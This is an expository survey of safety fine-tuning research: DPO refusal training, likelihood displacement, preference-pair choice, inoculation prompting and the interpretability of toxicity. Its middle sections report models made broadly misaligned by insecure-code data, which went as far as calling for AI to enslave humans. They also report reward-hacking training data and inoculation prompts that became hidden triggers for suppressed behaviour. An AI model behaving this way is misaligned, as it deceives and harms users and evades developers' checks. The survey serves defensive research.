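*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO. The first used pairs from an existing collection of harmful text and over-optimised the model without improving safety. The third used about 28,400 harmless-versus-harmful pairs from another public dataset, along with a second dataset, and had no useful effect.

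In the second attempt, each pair had a refusal as the preferred response and a harmful answer that the model had actually given as the rejected one. By the end of training, DPO's accuracy was close to 100% and its margin was 1.03, which Menezes and colleagues call perfect. But the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests, and it even complied with all four of the training prompts they tried.

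Despite their names, the two training scores measure only change since training began. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the refusal has become more likely relative to the harmful answer, even if the harmful answer is still far more likely. The margin is DPO's gap multiplied by β, which was 0.1 here. A margin of 1.03 therefore means a gap of 10.3, so the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer had grown about 30,000-fold. If the harmful answer was a billion times more likely before training, it was still about 34,000 times more likely afterward.

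A margin of 1 isn't the maximum, either. At 1.03, the weight on DPO's gradient is still 0.26, about half its starting value, so the loss could still have fallen considerably. Longer training or a higher learning rate might have changed the model's behaviour, at the risk of the over-optimisation seen in the first attempt. Menezes and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers should test the model's free-form responses before trusting these scores.

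SFT on 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, did work. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, up from somewhere between roughly 1% and 3%. It also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. Getting the mixture right took three rounds. In one early version, general data made up only about a tenth of the mixture, and the model refused half of the harmless requests.

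SFT keeps raising the probability of a refusal until it is likely, whereas DPO's gradient weight can shrink while the model is still more likely to comply than refuse. That makes SFT the natural first step for a model that almost never refuses. But the data and training settings also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two losses.

### Likelihood displacement

In the Manacá experiment, the refusal became about 4,900 times as likely. But DPO can also cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes *less* likely. Lowering the rejected response's probability is often the easier way to widen the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. If the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.5, raising it to 1 adds only 0.69 to the gap, while the rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss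 can keep improving whatever happens to the chosen response.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

The researchers produced displacement, in which training lowers the probability of the preferred response, with one-word answers to a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Only training on the pair with similar meanings, "No" and "Never", reversed the answer.

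The cause is how a model computes logits. It represents the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) and has another vector for each token. To get a token's logit, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. For one-word responses, DPO moves the text's vector towards the chosen word's vector and away from the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, most of what they have in common cancels out, and what remains may point towards a third word.

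In an invented example, each vector has two entries, one for agreement and one for mildness. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, 1), because "No" is milder and slightly closer to agreement. Each training step adds this difference to the text's vector, which raises the logit of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Yes" by 1.5, and lowers that of "Never" by 0.75.

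| Steps | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Training widens the lead of "No" over "Never" at every step, as DPO is designed to do, but by the third step the model's most likely answer is "Yes". Using a simplified model in which these vectors can change freely, Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, apart from the pair itself, the words that gain most are those whose vectors align best with the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected words.

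For longer responses, they derive a similarity score from the same theory, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES):

CHES = S(chosen) · S(rejected) − S(chosen) · S(chosen)

S(response) is the sum of the model's vectors for the text before each token of the response, and the dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Computing the score requires running the data through the model once, with no training.

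To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The chosen responses fell further in probability when the score was higher, and rose in the least similar pairs. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so two refusals with few words in common could still make a risky pair. Comparing only the model's final vectors for the two responses did not predict displacement either.

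*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a related explanation, in which changing the likelihood of one response also affects others with a similar meaning. In one test, a DPO step made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a negligible effect on an unrelated third response.

### When both responses refuse

Razin and colleagues then tried to use DPO to make two moderately safe models refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a general reward model picked the preferred response.

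Training lowered refusal rates instead of raising them. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. The training did not reward helpfulness for its own sake, so the drop was not a trade of safety for helpfulness.

The problem came from the preference pairs, more than 70% of which contained two refusals because the models already refused most unsafe prompts. In those pairs, DPO penalised one refusal to promote another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower length-adjusted CHES scores than pairs in which both responses refused or both complied. When only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores were kept, DPO raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about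 as well, but the refusal rate fell again beyond that.

This filter mostly deletes pairs without a clear contrast, so it doesn't support removing harmful responses, which contrast clearly with refusals. A developer who deleted every flagged response before forming pairs would have only acceptable responses to pair with each other. For unsafe prompts, most of those would be refusals, making the data close to the dataset that damaged these models.

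Razin and colleagues didn't include SFT on the refusals alone in their comparison of remedies, so the result doesn't show that pairs are better than that option. Deleting the flagged answers and then running SFT remains a reasonable choice, but running DPO on what is left after the deletion is much riskier.

When the researchers trained only on pairs in which both answers were compliant, refusals also fell, by about as much as with the full dataset. This is less surprising, since the chosen response in each pair is itself an example of compliance.

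General preference data can also reduce refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO after SFT lowered refusals of unsafe prompts by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it used human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. The drop was 6.8 points for a version of the model whose final stretch of pretraining focused on safety. A developer who has taught a model to refuse through SFT may therefore want the DPO data to include some pairs that rank a refusal above a harmful response, just to preserve that behavior.

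### Adding an SFT term

The obvious remedy for displacement is to reward the chosen response directly:

loss = DPO loss + λ × [−log P(chosen)]

The second term is ordinary SFT, and the constant λ sets its strength. It increases the loss when the chosen response becomes less likely, however well the model does on the gap. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, adding this term to the full dataset prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering by CHES raised refusals more. The SFT term can offset the effect of a bad pair, but it leaves the pair in the dataset. A developer could also filter the pairs and add the term.

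*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that an SFT term largely kept the chosen response's probability from falling in its DPO runs. It didn't test whether the probability would have fallen without the term, so this is only weak evidence that the term was responsible.

Other researchers change the DPO loss itself. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) presents a theory that, under mild conditions, ordinary DPO tends to push every response in the training data, including the chosen ones, down to about 37% of its reference probability or less. The paper's proposed loss raises that figure to 100%, which makes displacement less likely but doesn't rule it out. However, a new loss may not help much. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests.

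All of these remedies keep the chosen response from losing probability, so they help only if displacement is the problem. They might not have helped the second Manacá attempt, where the refusal was already gaining probability but hadn't gained enough.

### How bad the rejected response should be

Very similar pairs can be risky, but Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that rejecting the worst available response makes the two responses too different. They sampled 200 responses per prompt from each of four models and scored them with a reward model. From each set, they took the highest-scoring response, the lowest, one near the average, and those one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then ran DPO on all 21 possible pairings.

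The rejected response that worked best was usually the one scoring two standard deviations below the average, which is roughly the fifth worst of 200. When it was paired with a chosen response two standard deviations above the average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than with the usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. When the rejected response was only one standard deviation below the same chosen response, the model won 34.6%.

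Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one produced the lowest training loss of the pairings tracked, so the model had learned to tell those responses apart very well without becoming as good at answering. The worst of 200 responses may be an outlier that the model would rarely write again, in which case penalising it wastes a pair, as with the bizarre threats in the earlier calculation. Xiao and colleagues suggest rejecting the worst of five random samples instead, which takes less compute. Their tests measured helpfulness, but the argument should carry over to harmful answers, and it fits Di and colleagues' finding that convincing wrong solutions make good negative examples.

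Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how the choice of preference pairs affects safety. They ran supervised fine-tuning on six models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using data that included 50,000 safety examples, and then ran DPO with seven kinds of pairs for the same 10,000 prompts. The last column gives the six models' average attack success rate on 100 harmful requests.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Who checked which was better | Attack success |
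|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Model's own | Nobody | 57% |
| Larger model's answer | Model's own | Nobody | 55% |
| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own | Nobody | 54% |
| Best answer from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 28% |
| Original dataset's chosen answer | Original dataset's rejected answer | People | 26% |
| Best answer from all 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | Reward model | 22% |
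| Model's own best answer | Model's own worst | Reward model | 14% |

Wang and colleagues blame the pairing of responses from different models. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from a model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on those pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The researchers think the models learned to recognise another model's style but little about safety. Across all the datasets, attack success was lowest when the chosen and rejected responses were moderately easy to tell apart. But matching the pairs for length or relevance to the prompt, or cleaning up their formatting, didn't improve safety much, so the researchers couldn't say which features of style were responsible.

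The third column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. In the three worst methods, nobody checked that the model's own answer was the worse one. The models had already gone through safety training, so many of their own answers to harmful prompts were probably refusals, which DPO would have penalised. The four methods with a check did far better, including two that mixed answers from several models. Style may still matter, since the best of those four used the model's own answers.

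A response shouldn't be labeled as rejected just because it came from the weaker model. Someone needs to establish that it is harmful and that the chosen response isn't. Among pairs that pass this check, the most promising combine a harmful answer from the model being trained with a refusal in that model's own words. A model that never refuses can't readily produce the refusal, and would need supervised fine-tuning first.

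## Harmful examples kept as ordinary text with a warning or a prompt

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every response in its dataset, including any harmful ones. A developer who keeps a flagged answer in the dataset without penalising it or pairing it with a better one has to rely on other text in the example, such as a warning or an instruction, to change what the model learns. If a warning is part of the response, the model learns to write the warning as well. Developers usually mask the prompt, so an instruction there can affect how the model learns from the response without the model learning to write the instruction itself.

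### What unlabelled harmful answers teach

Fine-tuning on one kind of harmful answer can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary help and the response was code with an unmentioned security flaw. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did.

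The researchers then asked a set of questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. It called for AI to enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave users harmful or illegal advice. Betley and colleagues call this spread *emergent misalignment*. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

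Three comparison models help explain why the insecure-code models became broadly misaligned. One was trained on secure code, another on the same insecure code but with users who asked for it, for example to teach a class, and a third on answers that complied with harmful requests. None of them became misaligned in the same broad way, though the third did comply with harmful requests, which the insecure-code models mostly still refused. Betley and colleagues suggest that the models generalize from the assistant's apparent intent. Giving flawed code to someone who asked for working code looks malicious, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it doesn't.

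Flagged responses can be of either type, and a flag that records only "harmful" doesn't separate them. The answer about the former partner's email account complies with a harmful request, so training on it would probably make the model more compliant without making it generally hostile. Dangerous medical advice given to someone who asked in good faith is closer to the insecure code. Betley and colleagues cite work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and similar data produced misalignment rates of up to 40%.

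Harmful answers are usually a small part of a fine-tuning dataset, and the harmless majority can hide their effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then used a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to request answers formatted as Python strings. The rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and to 25.0% for one trained on 90%.

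Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations didn't entirely remove the problem. A model first trained only on insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python prompt, about ten times its rate without the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues call misconduct that appears only with such cues *conditional misalignment*. A developer who tests a model only on ordinary chat questions could easily miss it.

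### Warnings inside the response

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar tested whether adding an explicit warning to a harmful example teaches a model to avoid what the example shows. Enkhbayar fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights, on clean code mixed with different kinds of material about security flaws, then gave them new tasks in which such flaws could appear.

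| Material about security flaws | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs with the training warning |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code without a warning | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code marked "DO NOT USE" or similar | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about the flaws, with no code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions in fiction or news | 23.3% | 0% |
| None, but extra examples of secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

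The model trained with warnings wrote vulnerable code almost as often as the one trained without them, and it copied the warning into every output. The loss explains why. The probability of the whole training response is a product:

P(warning and code | request) = P(warning | request) × P(code | request and warning)

Training raises both the probability that the model writes the warning and the probability that it writes vulnerable code after the warning. If these are 0.8 and 0.95, the model will write both 76% of the time. Vulnerable code follows "DO NOT USE" in the training text, so the model learns to write it there, and the loss has no term that penalizes doing so.

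A label can still help if the developer uses it to control what the model writes, as in conditional training or Sam and colleagues' search procedure. Enkhbayar's warnings were not used this way, so the model could write the warning and then continue with the harmful text.

The experiment is small, with one author, one model and one type of harmful content. The rates for vulnerable code are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. With that sample size, the 6.7-point difference between warned and unwarned code has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The warnings may have helped somewhat, but they clearly left the rate far above the original 16.7%.

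Most prompts failed to correct the behaviour, but telling the model that its training might be compromised reduced the rate to 0%. Enkhbayar considers this impractical because the developer would already have to know about the problem, and the prompt might cause unnecessary refusals.

It is safer to teach from a flagged answer by describing its problem than by reproducing the harmful text. Models trained on prose about the flaws produced vulnerable code far less often than models trained on the flawed code itself, even when that code came with warnings. This fits the good results Maini and colleagues got from replacing harmful pages with refusals and explanations.

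### Asking for the bad behaviour in the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the harmful response unchanged but adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompt. For example, a rude reply might be paired with the instruction "Write a very mean and disrespectful response". The developer removes this instruction when the model is in use and expects the model to be less rude than one trained on the same replies without the instruction.

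Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed the idea with a harmless example, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added prompt, the model learned both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

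The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples from three datasets that normally cause it, including the insecure code. Broad misalignment fell sharply, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. For example, a model trained this way on insecure code kept writing it even without the prompt. The researchers think this is because their prompt described general malice and not the coding flaw.

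Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) aimed the prompts at the narrow behaviour itself in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. In one test, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 replies to Reddit posts, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five prompts that asked for abuse made the finished model less abusive than a comparison model that received a safety instruction only when in use. Stronger wording worked better, and the replies also became slightly more persuasive.

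The researchers suggest choosing a prompt by measuring how strongly it produces the bad behaviour before fine-tuning. The table gives the correlation between this measure and how well the prompt worked as an inoculation.

| Unwanted behaviour in the training data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Code written only to pass the visible test | 0.57 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer in mathematics | 0.57 |
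| Higher ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | 0.90 |
| Abusive replies on Reddit | 0.69 |

The correlations are useful but don't predict every result. In the mathematics task, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's answer was right. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the prompt much less effective. For the coding task, the table covers only Mixtral. The rule failed for another model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. None of the prompts made that model cheat before fine-tuning, but some still worked well as inoculations.

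### Inoculation compared with deletion

A developer who already knows which responses are harmful can delete them. In the coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues used a model trained only on correct solutions as the standard. Inoculation is more useful when a harmful response also contains something worth learning. Even when every coding example contained a cheating solution, two of the four inoculation prompts produced models that wrote more correct solutions than the original model. Wichers and colleagues think the examples still taught the models to follow instructions and write valid code.

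Inoculation is also useful when nobody knows which responses are harmful, because the same prompt can go before every example. Wichers and colleagues tried this on clean data and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks they trained for, but the model trained on clean Reddit replies became worse at following general instructions. Putting the prompt before a harmless response should therefore usually damage the model less than penalising that response would, but it can still do some damage.

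Inoculating safety data could also undermine safety training. To inoculate the answer about the former partner's email, a developer might add an instruction to help with the break-in, and training would then teach the model to obey a request for harm. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, inoculation made two of six models more likely to follow instructions asking for bad behaviour. One of them, trained to cheat on code, also complied more often with unrelated harmful requests. The researchers suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests. Longer training also appeared to weaken inoculation's protection in some of their preliminary tests.

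Deleting an answer avoids these problems if the answer is plainly harmful and has no other training value. Inoculation makes more sense for a large, mixed dataset in which the harmful answers are hard to find or are otherwise good.

### Why asking for the behaviour reduces it

The leading explanation is that the prompt makes the bad response less surprising to the model. The gradient of the ordinary loss raises a training token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If an insulting token has a probability of 0.02 after a normal prompt and 0.80 after a request for a rude reply, the request reduces this factor from 0.98 to 0.20. Training then changes the shared weights less, so less rudeness spreads to normal prompts.

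Tan and colleagues found evidence that the prompt's meaning matters. A prompt that described flawed code reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a very similar one that didn't mention flaws had no effect. After they trained a model to associate the name Bob with Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" kept it from learning to speak Spanish in general. A similar test with the name Alice and capital letters worked less well.

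In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on deliberately cruel answers, and a judge model scored its outputs for evil from 0 to 100. The model scored 91.7 after ordinary training and 31.6 when each training example included an inoculation prompt chosen at random from a set of three. On milder data, adding the prompts reduced the score from 34.3 to 2.0.

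They measured the signal by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that separates evil responses from good ones, and comparing it with the direction in which training was pushing that activity. Cosine measures how well the two directions line up, and a positive value means that training pushes the model towards evil. The average cosine was 0.0145 with neutral prompts and 0.0023 with inoculation prompts, so inoculation removed most of this push. Inoculation also lowered the loss on the evil answers, as the surprise explanation predicts.

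However, the push in this one direction can't be the full explanation, because inoculation still protected the model when Grant and colleagues removed that part of the gradient during training. They also tested *preventative steering*, which adds the evil direction to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards. This protected the model about as well as inoculation, with a score of 33.3, even though it can raise the loss. Reduced surprise therefore isn't necessary for every method of this type.

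In their experiments, inoculation did little for a model that was already evil. It lowered the model's score by only 0.7 points compared with unprotected training on the same data, while steering lowered it by 61 points. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better in a milder case, but it still lowered the score far less than steering did.

Inoculation could also block harmless habits in the same examples. When the evil answers were in capital letters, a model trained without inoculation used capitals for 99.4% of its text, compared with 54.8% for a model trained with the three prompts. A single fixed prompt almost completely stopped the model from learning to be evil, but also stopped it from learning to use capitals. The training setup may explain part of this, because Grant and colleagues applied the loss to the prompts as well as the responses, which they found made such side effects stronger.

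### When the prompt becomes a trigger

An inoculated model may still behave badly in situations that resemble the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found this in GPT-4.1, which they trained on 90 examples in which the assistant's answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography and 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 examples included a request for a distinctive answer format. When test questions included the same request, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

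The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, seven of the ten gave the name at most 1% of the time. Adding the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100% in the nine models that inoculation had protected, far above the original 31%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" and the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also made some models give the name again.

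The effect on broader behaviour was much smaller. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as a different inoculation prompt suppressed the Hitler answers in every run, and only prompts very similar to it brought them back.

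An explanation built into the user's request can have the same drawback. Dubiński and colleagues again tested training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, which had seemed harmless in Betley and colleagues' tests. GPT-4.1 models trained on this code gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers presented the questions as material for a class. GPT-4o's rate rose only to 0.3%.

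Training a model on its own responses reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When tested with that prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training responses also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a rate of 3.1% after training on another model's answers and reasoning, and 6.3% after training on the same responses with the reasoning removed.

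These differences may explain why inoculation has looked better in commercial training. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% and began using it in production. Anthropic applied it in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own responses and writes out its reasoning. It measured the reduction without the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't show how the models behave when someone adds the prompt back.

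Even when harmful examples are labelled with an invented word that users would never type by accident, the model can misbehave without it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that misalignment rose under all three test prompts that resembled the training prompts but left out the word. Negating the training prompt often brought out the behaviour too, although results varied widely between training runs.

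*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts which restored more of the suppressed behaviour produced internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did, so a developer looking for such triggers could use it to decide which prompts to test first.

### How clean examples can strengthen a trigger

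Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding good examples can strengthen the effect of bad ones rather than weaken it. Their bad examples showed *reward hacking*, in which an assistant games the stated way of scoring a task instead of doing the task well. Each had a system prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The good examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks, with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

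The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples in each run, then tested it on general questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers under each prompt, measured at the point in training when the rate under the inoculation prompt was highest.

| Training data | With the inoculation prompt | With the normal assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bad examples only | 6.7% | Close to the untrained model |
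| 20% bad, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| 27% bad, 73% clean | 15.7% | 3.7% |

The untrained model's rate under the inoculation prompt was 4.3%. A dataset with about 194 bad examples produced a much stronger trigger than one with 970, while behaviour under the normal prompt hardly changed. A similar prompt that didn't describe reward hacking also brought out part of the effect, with a rate of 9.5% for the 20% mixture.

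Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, a statistical model that estimates how much two features of the examples, the type of task and the inoculation prompt, each contribute to an outcome.

| Text | Type of task from training | Inoculation prompt | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad training example | Present | Present | Present |
| Clean training example | Present | Absent | Absent |
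| General test question | Absent | Present | Depends on what training linked it to |

If every training example is bad, the task and the prompt always appear together, so the data can't show which one goes with the bad behaviour. The regression penalizes large changes from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that the task is the more prominent feature, so linking the behaviour to the task takes a smaller change. General questions don't contain the training task, so little misconduct appears in the answers. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the behaviour, makes the prompt the better explanation. The same prompt then brings out the behaviour on a general question.

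They summarise the account in a formula for the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

share = 1 / [1 + c/bad + c/(a + q × clean)]

"Bad" and "clean" are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents how hard it is to link the behaviour to the task, and c, which is much larger, represents how hard it is to link it to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples give a share of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises the share to 76%, but adding as many unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

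Tests with other clean data broadly fit this account. With bad examples held at 20% of the data, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 15.7% when the clean examples were closely matched tasks, 9.7% when they were general instructions, and 6.0% when they were school mathematics problems. The effect also appeared outside inoculation prompting. Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 number lists from a German-speaking copy of itself, all for a user called Michael, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists from the ordinary model for other users, it answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael. None of the lists contained a German word.

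The language experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, and the regression is only a possible explanation. It doesn't explain, for example, why a large enough set of bad examples sometimes teaches the behaviour without any clean ones. But it may explain why meaningless tags work in some experiments and not in others. In Grant and colleagues' tests, every training example was evil, and neutral prompts left 95% of the evil behaviour in place. Korbak and colleagues' tags probably worked because the model saw many good sentences with a different tag.

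Adding a special prompt to flagged responses but not to similar harmless ones can confine a behaviour to that prompt, but it can also turn the prompt into a trigger, as Clarke and colleagues warn. Developers could remove this contrast by putting the prompt before both kinds of response. Wichers and colleagues' results on clean data suggest that the side effects are often acceptable, but Clarke and colleagues haven't tested whether this prevents the trigger.

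The developer should test the finished model with the training prompt, similar prompts and opposite ones, because testing the flagged examples alone could miss an effect that appears only in the full training mixture. If the prompt does act as a trigger, further training could teach the model to answer as it would without the prompt, even when the prompt is present. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) takes this approach. Anyone can restore the prompt in a model with public weights, so deleting the flagged responses is more cautious for such models.

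## What examination of model internals shows

When a prompt brings back behaviour that training seemed to have removed, training must have left the behaviour in the model and changed only when it appears. Penalising a flagged response could work the same way. The effect should last if the penalty removes the mechanism that produces the harmful text, but if it only suppresses that mechanism, later fine-tuning or a small edit to the weights could restore the behaviour.

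### Finding toxicity inside a model

As a model processes a token, it keeps a running vector for it, and each layer adds something to that vector. Much of what the layers add comes from *neurons*, each of which has two vectors of its own. The first, the key, determines how strongly the neuron responds to the running vector. The strength of this response is the neuron's *activation*. The second vector, the value, is what the neuron contributes:

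new running vector = old running vector + activation 1 × value 1 + activation 2 × value 2 + …

The model turns the final running vector into logits, so a neuron whose value vector points towards an insult makes that insult more likely whenever the neuron's activation is positive.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, searched for such neurons in GPT-2 medium, an older model with about 98,000 of them. They first trained a *linear probe* on about 560,000 online comments labeled for toxicity. A linear probe is a simple classifier that gives each entry of the running vector a weight, and this one classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe's weights also form a direction, and the researchers selected the 128 value vectors closest to it. Some of these promoted swear words and others milder insults such as "arrogant" and "smug".

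A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Lee and colleagues tested whether the direction their probe found affected the output. They subtracted it from the model's internal activations as the model wrote. On 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245.

### What DPO left in place

Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 with DPO on pairs of continuations. The chosen, non-toxic continuations were GPT-2's most likely text, and the rejected, toxic ones came from steering GPT-2 towards the probe's direction. SFT on the chosen continuations alone would probably have changed little, since GPT-2 already assigned them high probability, so most of the information about toxicity came from the rejected ones. DPO reduced toxicity to 0.208 and slightly worsened GPT-2's predictions of ordinary text.

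The weights hardly changed. Every part of the network, including the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons became less active because the running vector that reached them had shifted. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons' value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but these changes still contributed to it because inactive neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations. A change of −0.5 multiplied by an activation of −0.1 adds 0.05 in the direction of the shift, and many such contributions add up.

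The researchers then made a handful of the toxic neurons respond more strongly, without any retraining. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency. In this model, DPO had suppressed the toxic tendency but left the parts that produced it working.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute how much of the improvement came from reducing the activation of the toxic neurons. They trained four models on the same kind of pairs, then used *activation patching*, which sets selected neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons account for DPO's effect, patching them should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO did.

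| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Patching the 256 most toxic neurons | Patching every neuron that moved away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. Yang and colleagues divide the neurons that contributed to this effect into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Activations fell in the neurons whose vectors point towards toxicity and rose in those whose vectors point away from it.

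Patching all four groups matched or nearly matched DPO. This is not very surprising, because together the groups contain every neuron whose contribution moved away from toxicity, which is 52% to 58% of the total. Patching leaves out the neurons that moved towards toxicity, which probably explains why it beat DPO in two of the models.

In both studies, DPO makes small, widespread changes and leaves the toxic neurons nearly unchanged. Lee and colleagues' restoration experiment shows that a few of these neurons are enough to produce toxic text. It doesn't show that reducing their activation was DPO's main effect, and the patching results suggest that it wasn't.

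Both studies rely mainly on a single direction for toxicity. When Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed towards one kind of toxic language and away from another, so the neurons no longer fit cleanly into the four groups. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also reports that toxicity is spread across layers, and that a method similar to one used to remove factual knowledge worked poorly for removing toxicity.

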